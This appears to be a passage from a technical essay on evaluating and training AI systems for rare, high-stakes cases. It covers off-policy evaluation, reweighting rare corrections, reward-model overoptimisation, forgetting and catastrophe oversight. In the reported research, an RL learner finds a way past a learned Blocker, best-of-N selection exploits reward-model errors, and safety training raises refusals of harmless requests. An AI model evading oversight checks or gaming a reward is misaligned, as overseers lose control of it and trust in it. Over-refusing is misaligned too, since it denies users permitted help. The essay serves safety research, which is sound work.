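Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from data gathered while another was acting. It is useful when trying out the new policy would be dangerous or expensive. If the system makes a single decision, the weight is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. For a sequence of actions, the weight of the whole run is the product of these ratios:

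w = [new(a₁|s₁) ÷ old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [new(a_H|s_H) ÷ old(a_H|s_H)],

where H is the number of steps. How the world responds to each action doesn't enter the product, because it is the same under both policies and cancels.

Suppose an old software agent asks its user for confirmation at half of its steps, and a new one will ask at 90% of them. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 1.8 if the old agent asked and by 0.2 if it didn't. For 10,000 logged runs, the effective sample size is about 71 if each run has ten steps and about 0.5 if each has twenty. More generally, the variance of this estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps (Bossens and Thomas, 2024, *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*).

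More data doesn't reliably make importance weighting more accurate at realistic sample sizes. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) estimated the value of one policy in a small grid world from logs of another that rarely went to the same places. When they used products of ratios as weights, the mean squared error was 9.7 with 100 logged runs, 1,661 with 200 and 294 with 500. Errors like these occur when a few runs happen to get very large weights.

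Most remedies reduce the variance by accepting some bias. Normalising divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes in the log. But if the log contains only one run, the normalised estimate is that run's outcome, whatever the new policy would have done. This bias shrinks as the log grows, but Elvira and colleagues caution that it can be large in small and medium samples.

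Clipping caps the weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a health-coaching chatbot from its logs with a cap of 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights. A cap that affects so few weights can still reduce the influence of rare states. In the example above, a cap of 50 would affect only the ten rare requests in 10,000, halving their influence and lowering the expected estimate from 0.68% to about 0.43%.

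Flattening, a similar method, raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the same example, taking the square root of the weights increases the effective sample size from 925 to about 9,200. But the rare requests then supply only about 1% of the total weight, so the reviewers get a precise estimate for a setting where 1% of requests are rare, instead of the 10% they wanted.

Other remedies leave some steps out of the product. An outcome can't depend on actions taken after it, so the evaluator can drop the later ratios without bias. This does little for a harm that appears only at the end of a run. A more aggressive method keeps only the most recent ratios, which fails if an early action causes a late harm. Bossens and Thomas tested this method on an agent that most positions carry onwards whatever it does, so its first move decides where it ends up. In the largest version, the mean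 squared error was 0.30 with the full product and 23.7 with only the recent steps.

Their own method drops the ratios for states in which the choice of action makes no difference, which reduced the error in that task to 0.003. They find these states by fitting a model to the log and checking where the predicted values of all actions are within a small tolerance of each other. The bias is at most the number of dropped ratios times the sum of the tolerance and the model's error. That error is likely to be largest in rare states. For example, if every logged car stayed put behind a stopped school bus, the model would have no data on what happens when a car drives on, and it could wrongly treat the choice as unimportant.

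An evaluator can also avoid the product by weighting each state and action by how often the new policy would reach it, divided by how often the old policy did. In a simulated taxi task with long runs, this method had a mean squared error of 232, compared with 8,234 for normalised products. It did very badly in the task with the decisive first move, with an error of 758, because it assumes a stable long-run pattern of visits and that task has none.

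Doubly robust estimates combine weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

m(s, new) + w × (r − m(s, a)),

where m(s, new) is the model's prediction for the new policy in state s, m(s, a) is its prediction for the logged action, and r is what actually happened. The second term uses the log to correct the model. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences and show that the estimate remains unbiased while being much more accurate than importance sampling on benchmark problems. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a version with normalised weights and another that also mixes in purely model-based estimates. These accept some bias in return for lower variance.

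Adding a good model can greatly reduce the error of importance sampling, though a poor model can increase it. In a randomised version of Bossens and Thomas's first task, adding a model reduced the error of normalised importance sampling from 8.2 to 0.84. In the taxi task with the longest runs, it raised the error from 8,234 to 11,982. For a rare state, the correction term depends on the few times the old policy visited it, and if the policy never did, nothing corrects the model's estimate. The same concern applies to *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes simulating the new agent's runs with a model learned from logs instead of using ratios.

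### Collecting the missing cases

None of these remedies adds information about rare states. Li and colleagues therefore combine existing logs with a small number of new test runs, which they call probes, and choose the probes to make

Σ p(s, a)² ÷ q(s, a)

as small as possible. Here p is how often the new policy visits each state and takes each action, and q is the same for the logs and probes combined. The sum equals the average squared weight, so dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size. In the example of the new setting with 10% rare requests, the sum is 10.8, of which the rare requests contribute 10. Reviewing 100 more rare requests would raise the effective sample size from 925 to about 5,800, and reviewing 1,100 more would raise it to 11,100.

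In the grid world, the old policy mostly stays on the left, while the new one heads for a goal on the right. With weights based on visits, the mean squared error was 8.8 with 100 logged runs and still 5.7 with 500. Adding five well-chosen probes to the 100 runs reduced it to 0.085. Five runs of the new policy gave 0.74, and five runs with random actions gave 8.5. The advantage over running the new policy mostly disappeared with 100 or more probes.

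Random exploration is thus a poor way to fill such gaps. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that, for single decisions, choosing uniformly among all actions can produce very inaccurate estimates when the sample is small. For sequences, an evaluator also has to reach the rare state through steps that the environment allows, which is difficult in practice because the evaluator can't always start a conversation at, say, its thirtieth message.

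### Evaluating human feedback from logs

Off-policy evaluation usually assumes a score for every step, but people often give only one score at the end. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, estimate what that final score would be under a new policy. They divide each final score among the steps of the run, requiring that the shares add up to the score and that similar situations get similar shares. Any standard method can then use the shares as step-by-step scores.

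One test of importance sampling used a tutoring system that chose whether students should solve a problem alone, get hints or see the solution. The outcome was students' improvement between two exams. Logs from 1,148 students over four years were used to predict the results of four policies used with 140 students in the fifth year. With importance sampling, the average error was 0.57, compared with 0.77 when the whole score was assigned to the last step, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Importance sampling was no better at picking the best policy, and ranking four policies is a small test.

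Dividing up the score could work poorly for rare states. If one unusual message ruined a conversation, the method should assign it most of the blame. But if that message looks similar to many harmless ones, the requirement that similar situations get similar shares will spread the blame to the harmless messages.

People can also fill gaps in a log by judging what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, show that adding these judgements as extra cases can bias the estimate even when every judgement is correct. In their example, two states are equally common, and every action earns a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log has one case from each state, both with the action "up". An annotator correctly adds that "down"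 in the first state would also have earned 1. The log now has two cases from the first state and one from the second, so for a policy that chooses "down" in the first state, importance sampling gives 2/3 instead of 0.5.

The ratio corrects for which action the policy chose, but not for the annotation's effect on how often the first state appears. Tang and Wiens avoid this problem by giving each original case a total weight of 1 and splitting that weight between the action that occurred and the annotated alternatives. In the example, the two entries for the first state each count as half a case, and the estimate is again 0.5.

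The same problem could arise if clinicians write alternative replies for crisis conversations but not for ordinary ones. Adding each alternative as a new conversation makes crises look more common. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 1,000 logged runs, adding perfect annotations this way increased the typical error from 0.113 to 0.128, even though the effective sample size rose from 77 to 207. Splitting the weight reduced the error to 0.013. The error was 0.070 when the annotations instead described what would happen if the old policy took over after the alternative action, which is easier for a clinician to judge. These annotations came from the simulator, so the results don't show how well real clinicians would do.

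### When the policy moves away from its reward model

Developers face a similar mismatch when they train a policy with a reward model. Overseers compare replies written by an initial policy, but training shifts the policy toward replies that were rare in those comparisons. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the replies stalls or falls.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data from the initial policy may not solve this. A reward model usually can't match human judgement everywhere, so training trades accuracy on some replies for accuracy on others. The best trade-off for the initial policy's replies generally differs from the best one for the current policy's, even with unlimited comparisons.

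Their correction retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each the weight

w = [current(A) × current(B)] ÷ [initial(A) × initial(B)],

where A and B are the two replies and each factor is a policy's probability of writing that reply. Comparisons between replies that the current policy is likely to write therefore count for more. Training then continues with the new reward model, and the cycle can repeat without any new labels.

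The experiments tested this on summarising Reddit posts and on short chatbot replies, mostly using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The figures below are the percentage of replies that this model rated above a reference reply.

| Task and model | Standard training | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
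| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement is consistent, but the weights explain only part of it. The method also changes a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. Standard training always measures closeness to the initial policy, while the new method moves this reference point forward each cycle. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training scored 59.6%, moving the reference point alone scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without reweighting.

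To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues also made the weights nearly equal by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what full-strength weights would do in a language model. Ackermann and colleagues used full-strength weights only in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the method came close to the best possible policy and standard training stalled.

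A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so in theory the condition that every case of interest can occur in the sample always holds. But a reply with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly be missing from the 278,496 pairs in the training data. The error bound reflects this by growing in proportion to the largest possible weight.

The correction also doesn't make rare prompts count for more. The weight is the ratio of the probabilities that two policies assign to the same reply to the same prompt, so the probability of the prompt itself cancels. Crisis messages therefore keep, on average, about the same small share of the total weight as before. A developer who expects more of them once the model is in use would need a second weight for the prompts, which would bring the same problems as the ten cases weighted at 100.

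### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that 99.9% of the replies an initial policy writes to some prompt deserve a score of 0.9, and the reward model gives them 0.9. The other 0.1% are harmful and deserve 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001, but a policy trained to maximise its score will learn to write a harmful reply every time.

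Even a little optimisation can cause problems. Best-of-N, a common method, samples N replies and returns the one with the highest score. In this example, the chance of returning a harmful reply is 0.1% when N is 1, about 10% when N is 100, and about 63% when N is 1,000. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and the harmful reply becomes more likely only because the highest-scoring reply is chosen from a larger sample.

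This loss is called regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than a better policy would. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), cited by Ackermann and colleagues, shows that a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret when the distribution shifts.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how well any method can do when it selects from a model's replies using an imperfect reward model. In the worst case,

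regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the initial policy's replies. C measures how poorly the initial policy covers the replies that the better policy would give, and it equals the average squared importance weight between the two policies. If good replies have a probability of one in a thousand, C is about 1,000. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the regret can then be at least 0.25, however much computing power the developer uses. The reason is that the reward model may be wrong about precisely those rare good replies, and the average error barely registers it.

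This bound describes the worst case, and real reward models may make less damaging mistakes. But Huang and colleagues also observed the problem in practice. On a set of school mathematics questions, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their alternative limits how strongly selection can favour replies that are improbable under the initial policy, and its accuracy did not fall as N grew. However, this limit also holds back rare replies that really are better.

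These results make it hard to set the proper weight of a rare correction in advance, because the relevant distribution is the one the trained policy will produce, and that policy depends on the corrections. A mistake about a reply that currently occurs once in 100,000 samples could matter more than all the others if optimisation makes that reply common. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by asking overseers to judge fresh replies from the current policy at intervals during training, much as DAgger repeatedly collects a teacher's actions. Reweighting old comparisons needs no new judgements, but it works best while the policy is close to the one the overseers saw.

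## Does extra weight on rare corrections survive training?

Suppose a developer multiplies each rare correction's term in the training objective by 100, so that it counts as much as 100 ordinary examples. If the learner can't fit all its data, this changes what it learns. For example, the learner that had to give the same number in two states would move its answer from 0.001 to about 0.09. But a large network can usually fit the common and the rare examples at once, so the extra weight has much less effect on what it learns.

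### Why the weight can fade

Consider a chatbot that hands a conversation to a person whenever a score is above zero. The score depends on a number x between 0 and 1 that measures how distressed the message sounds:

score = k × (x − c),

where c is the boundary and k is how steeply the score rises. The training data contain an ordinary message at x = 0, which the chatbot should handle itself, and a rare one at x = 1, which it should hand over. With an exponential loss and a weight of w on the rare message, training minimises

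exp(−k × c) + w × exp(−k × (1 − c)).

Any boundary between 0 and 1 gets both messages right. For a given k, the loss is lowest at

c = 1/2 − ln(w) ÷ (2k).

If w is 100 and k is 10, the boundary is at about 0.27, so the chatbot hands over a new message at 0.4. But training can always lower the loss further by making the score steeper, and as k grows, the boundary moves back towards the middle. When k reaches 100, the boundary is at about 0.48 and the chatbot keeps the message at 0.4. The training error stays at zero throughout because the chatbot always gets both training messages right, so the change can't be detected from it.

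Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a weight of 100 is the same as including 100 copies of it. Adding copies doesn't move the midpoint between the two messages, but adding a new correction can. For example, if an overseer also corrected a message at 0.6, the boundary would eventually settle at about 0.3.

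### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019) brought the fading to wide attention in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early on, but no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. For each of 17 weightings, they labeled the test images by majority vote over nine runs. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time.

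L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. In the chatbot example, such a penalty would stop k from growing, so the effect of a weight of 100 would depend on the penalty. The boundary would be at 0.27 if k stopped at 10 and at 0.38 if it stopped at 20. Byrd and Lipton object that nobody knows how to choose a penalty that gives a weight its intended effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, though they could not explain why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve the effect.

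Despite these results, weights can still matter in language models, because short fine-tuning ends before their effect fades. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle, but developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear model can get every example right, weights change how fast training approaches its limit but not the limit itself. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves the bound. Weights do affect the final result when the model can't get every example right, which is inevitable when overseers give conflicting verdicts on the same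 reply, as OpenAI's clinicians sometimes did.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the loss function. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution shrinks exponentially as its margin (how far its score lies on the correct side of zero) grows. Multiplying that contribution by 100 is like reducing the margin by 4.6, which hardly matters once margins are in the hundreds. If the loss instead shrinks as 1 ÷ margin, a weight of 100 is like dividing the margin by 100, which matters however large the margin is. The chatbot's boundary would then settle at about 0.09. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, a loss of this type beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

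Even when weights do last, the ratio of class frequencies may be too small a weight. In Wang and colleagues' theory, a good weight is roughly the cube of that ratio, or 1,000 for a class that is ten times rarer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer, which often can't fit all the data. For a squared loss and bell-shaped data, the weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

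r + (r − 1) × δ ÷ (2π − δ),

where π is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of retrained parameters per example. If π is 20% and δ is 0.2, the weight is 7 instead of the usual 4. No weight equalises the error rates once δ reaches 2π. For a class that makes up 0.1% of the data, the developer would therefore need more than 500 examples for each retrained parameter.

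### Training for the worst group

Another approach is to set the weights during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the examples into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. The version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

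Extra weight does little if the network fits all its training data. In a task of telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of training images correctly in every group, but only 41.1% of new images from the worst group. Every group's training loss was near zero, so reweighting the groups changed little. On bird photographs, however, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even without extra regularisation.

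A much stronger L2 penalty changed the celebrity result. The network could no longer fit every image, so the training method affected which ones it got wrong. It scored 37.8% on the rare group with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the penalty didn't help but stopping training early did.

Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately and compared accuracy on the worst group. The fixed weights below made every group count equally.

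| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On sentence pairs, fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others, and the worst group did slightly worse.

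Very small groups remain hard to learn from. For the smallest bird group, which had 56 training images, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images. For the largest group, it was 1.0 point lower. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C ÷ √n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy on birds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. But group DRO can't prioritize a rare kind of state unless someone has defined it as a group.

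### Oversampling the wrong failures

Extra weight does have an effect in short fine-tuning, but it can also do damage. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) fine-tuned a model for one epoch to judge how safely chatbots respond in sensitive conversations. The model scores replies on six criteria and flags possible crises. Its target scores blended the scores of three commercial models. On each criterion, the models that seemed most reliable when compared with one psychologist's ratings counted for more.

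Failures were rare in the data, so Keeman and Keeman included each one three times in the training data. But 92% of the failures involved unsafe advice or poor boundaries, such as encouraging a user to become dependent on the chatbot, and 69% involved nothing else. Boundary failures therefore rose from 17% of cases to 36% of the training data, and advice failures from 6% to 13%. The model began to mark replies down indiscriminately on both criteria and became worse at ranking them. Adjusting the scores afterwards recovered only about 16% of the gap in overall agreement.

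The next version repeated only the failures that involved neither advice nor boundaries. Except in the last row, the figures below measure agreement with the target scores, where 1 is perfect.

| | Before fine-tuning | All failures tripled | Only the under-represented failures repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
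| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

After the repair, agreement on advice and boundaries was still slightly below where it started. The evidence is also limited, because the targets depend on one psychologist's judgement and the figures cover all 3,000 messages in the study, only 173 of which were explicitly kept out of training. Still, the failures that a developer groups as "rare" may mostly be of one or two fairly common types, in which case tripling them all would mostly add more of those types.

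### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

Extra weight only affects examples that are still in the training data. A system that learns from its own experience collects less data about a danger as it gets better at avoiding that danger.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduces a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to show the consequences. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it increases with height, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the game ends. The best strategy is to move left above some height and right below it.

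A network trained by Q-learning finds a good strategy quickly. It then rarely visits the edge, so falls become a tiny share of its training data, while it keeps training on data in which higher positions earn more reward. Eventually the network moves right everywhere and falls off again. A lookup table would not have this problem, because updating one entry does not change the others.

Their remedy is a separate "fear model" that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It keeps its own store of the states that led up to catastrophes, and these supply half of its training examples however rare they become. The Q-learning target for each action is then

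reward + best estimated value of the next state − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With this addition, the players stopped falling within 14 runs. If the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, the penalty costs at most λ × ε in average reward. With the λ of 40 that they used and an ε of 0.1%, that is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the recorded catastrophes more often, which is close to giving them extra weight, but this did no better than ordinary Q-learning. They suspect the learner also needs a warning about the states leading up to a catastrophe. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

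### Human intervention in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep a learner from ever causing a catastrophe. A person watched the learner play for about four and a half hours and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions and take over from the person.

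In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. For comparison, the researchers trained systems without any blocking but with a large penalty for each catastrophe. These systems never stopped causing catastrophes.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained Pong player attempted a catastrophic action with learning on and with learning off. They also compared sampling actions from the policy with always taking the most probable action.

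| Attempts per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Randomness can't explain the attempts, because they became more frequent without it as long as learning continued. They probably happened because updates from ordinary play kept overwriting what the player had learned about the danger. Even after the player had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker avoided this problem because it was a separate network that the player's updates couldn't change.

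The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of that level and score more points, so the learner could gain from deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it learned to get past the Blocker by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. The researchers had given blocked and unblocked examples equal total weight when training the Blocker, but reweighting examples cannot make up for a kind of danger that is missing from them.

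A few wrong labels can matter a great deal when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

The person's time was the other obstacle. In Pong, each observation took about 0.8 seconds to check, one in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, so

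0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. Once the player had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days. Overseers therefore get far more rare corrections per hour early in training, or from a system that seeks out dangers on purpose.

### Replay in language models

Developers of language models limit forgetting by mixing earlier material into later training, a method called replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes combining a base model's original training data with new examples that the base model generates. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting in small models by penalising changes in a model's predictions on text it had generated. This worked only if the model had enough spare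 capacity to learn the new material without overwriting the old.

Their tests measured general abilities, so they can't show whether rare corrections survive. If a model generates replay text at random, rare situations will be as scarce in it as they are in a random review. *GR-SAP* (2026) addresses this by choosing replay examples deliberately. Safety examples make up 10% of its fine-tuning data, and half of them are difficult cases when enough are available. Difficult cases then make up about 5% of the data, compared with less than 1% under random sampling. Outside safety, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) likewise found that repeating hard examples during fine-tuning improved results most, while repeating easy ones made them worse.

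In reinforcement learning, extra weight on a prompt can have no effect. A common method samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, none is above average, and the prompt contributes nothing to training even if its weight is multiplied by 100. The model therefore learns nothing from a rare prompt that it gets wrong every time.

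Training on other prompts can undo what a model has learned. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to prompts that a model had previously answered correctly every time. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Devoting about 2% of training prompts to such reviews raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.25% to 64.06%. Increasing the share to 4% or 10% did not raise accuracy further, and delaying a review made the model forget more. These were reasoning tasks, but the same should apply to safety corrections trained this way. If so, developers would do better to retest a rare correction at regular intervals than to give it a large weight once.

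The training method also matters. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training on a model's own current outputs causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Too much safety material can make a model less likely to comply with harmless requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the data mixture, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. Refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed about half of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in compliance. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that the same replay examples can have different effects depending on what the model is trained to match. If it is trained to match the earlier model's outputs, replay may preserve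 that model's mistakes as well.

Some developers use a controller that adjusts the amount of replay automatically, with a validation set to detect forgetting. According to *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026), such a controller protects only behaviours that the validation set covers. If developers draw that set from ordinary use, it will contain few rare requests, and the controller could easily miss that the model had forgotten a correction for them.

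## How should severity count against rarity?

A developer has to decide how much weight a rare correction deserves before considering whether extra weight survives training. How much it deserves depends partly on how much harm the error does.

### Costs in the running example

Suppose an ordinary error in the running example costs 1 unit and a failure on a rare request costs c units. Over 1,000,000 requests,

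total loss = 1,998 + 50 × c.

Rare failures occur in 0.005% of requests and ordinary errors in about 0.2%, so the rare failures do more total harm if each is more than 40 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

| Cost of a rare failure | Total loss | Share from rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2,498 | 20% |
| 40 | 3,998 | 50% |
| 100 | 6,998 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 51,998 | 96% |

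An evaluator who guesses that c is 100, but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, only knows that the share is between 20% and 96%. An error in the failure rate has the same effect, because the rate is multiplied by c. If 0.5% of rare requests fail instead of 5%, the share at c = 1,000 falls from 96% to 71%. Ten rare requests in a random review are too few to distinguish these two rates.

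Decisions are often less sensitive to severity than the shares are. Suppose the developer can either eliminate the rare failures, which reduces total harm by 50 × c, or halve the ordinary errors, which reduces it by 999. The first is better whenever c is above 20, so people who put c at 100 and at 1,000 can agree on what to do. If there turn out to be only five rare failures, the break-even point rises to 200, and the two estimates lead to different choices. It helps to work out the break-even point before arguing about the exact severity.

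### Average, tail or limit

Minimising expected cost is only one possible objective. Another is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the formula

CVaR = min over t of [t + (1 ÷ α) × average of max(L − t, 0)],

where L is the loss on a case and the best t is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which an adversary reweights the cases to make the average loss as high as possible, but can't multiply any case's weight by more than 1 ÷ α. Unlike group DRO, this doesn't require anyone to define the groups in advance.

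The table shows CVaR in the running example when a rare failure costs 1,000.

| α | Requests in the tail | Now | Rare failures halved | Ordinary errors halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5.20 | 2.70 | 5.10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50.95 | 25.98 | 50.95 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With α at 1%, the tail contains every error, so CVaR is 100 times the average and favours the same repairs. At 0.1%, halving the ordinary errors doesn't lower CVaR, because enough of them remain to fill the tail. At 0.001%, even halving the rare failures doesn't lower it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related training problem called "blindness to success". If the worst outcomes are all equally bad and make up more than α of the total, the learner gets no signal to improve and ignores strategies that succeed.

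Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to chatbots in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They point out that a limit on average harm lets very safe replies offset a few very harmful ones. Their objective takes the worst fraction of replies to each prompt, then averages over prompts. This makes rare bad replies count for more, but crisis prompts that make up 0.1% of the data still get 0.1% of the weight. A developer worried about rare prompts would have to apply CVaR across prompts as well.

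Liu and colleagues doubt that one α suits every use, since a small α makes sense for medical advice but could make a creative-writing assistant needlessly cautious. They therefore trained a single model that takes α as an input, and it performed about as well as models trained separately for each level. A small α also leaves few examples to learn from, since at 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 sampled replies has only one in the tail. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling bad replies more often.

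A developer can also set a limit on the probability of catastrophe and make the system as useful as possible within it. The limit has to cover the whole period of use. A one-in-a-million chance per request gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000,000 requests. Keeping the total chance below 1% over the same requests requires a chance of about one in 100 million per request, which is very hard to verify.

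This objective requires deciding which failures count as catastrophes, but not exactly how severe each one is. But it treats all catastrophes alike, whether they kill one person or a thousand, and doesn't reward reducing the risk below the limit.

### When an average is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes when average performance is good enough in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces, and the mistakes it makes before it adapts cost little. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

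ρ × k × √T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows. Christiano acknowledges that the standard proof doesn't cover neural networks, but expects them to behave similarly.

The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives wrong opening hours, but not for a car passing a stopped school bus, where a single decision could kill a child.

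### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate problem. His framework, learning with catastrophes, replaces the severity number with a yes-or-no judgement. The system acts in episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the system observed and did. A separate judge, the catastrophe oracle, decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the system has real users. There is no time to consult the oracle during real use.

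The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle. The framework assumes that some policy never produces such a transcript, whatever the environment does. That assumption would be false if the oracle judged only outcomes, because some environments lead to disaster no matter how the system acts.

In the online version, the system learns while it is in use, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure. In the batch version, it first gets a set of training episodes in which catastrophes aren't penalised, and it is judged only on its behaviour afterwards. In both versions, the probability of catastrophe is reported separately from the reward, so catastrophes are visible even when the average reward is high.

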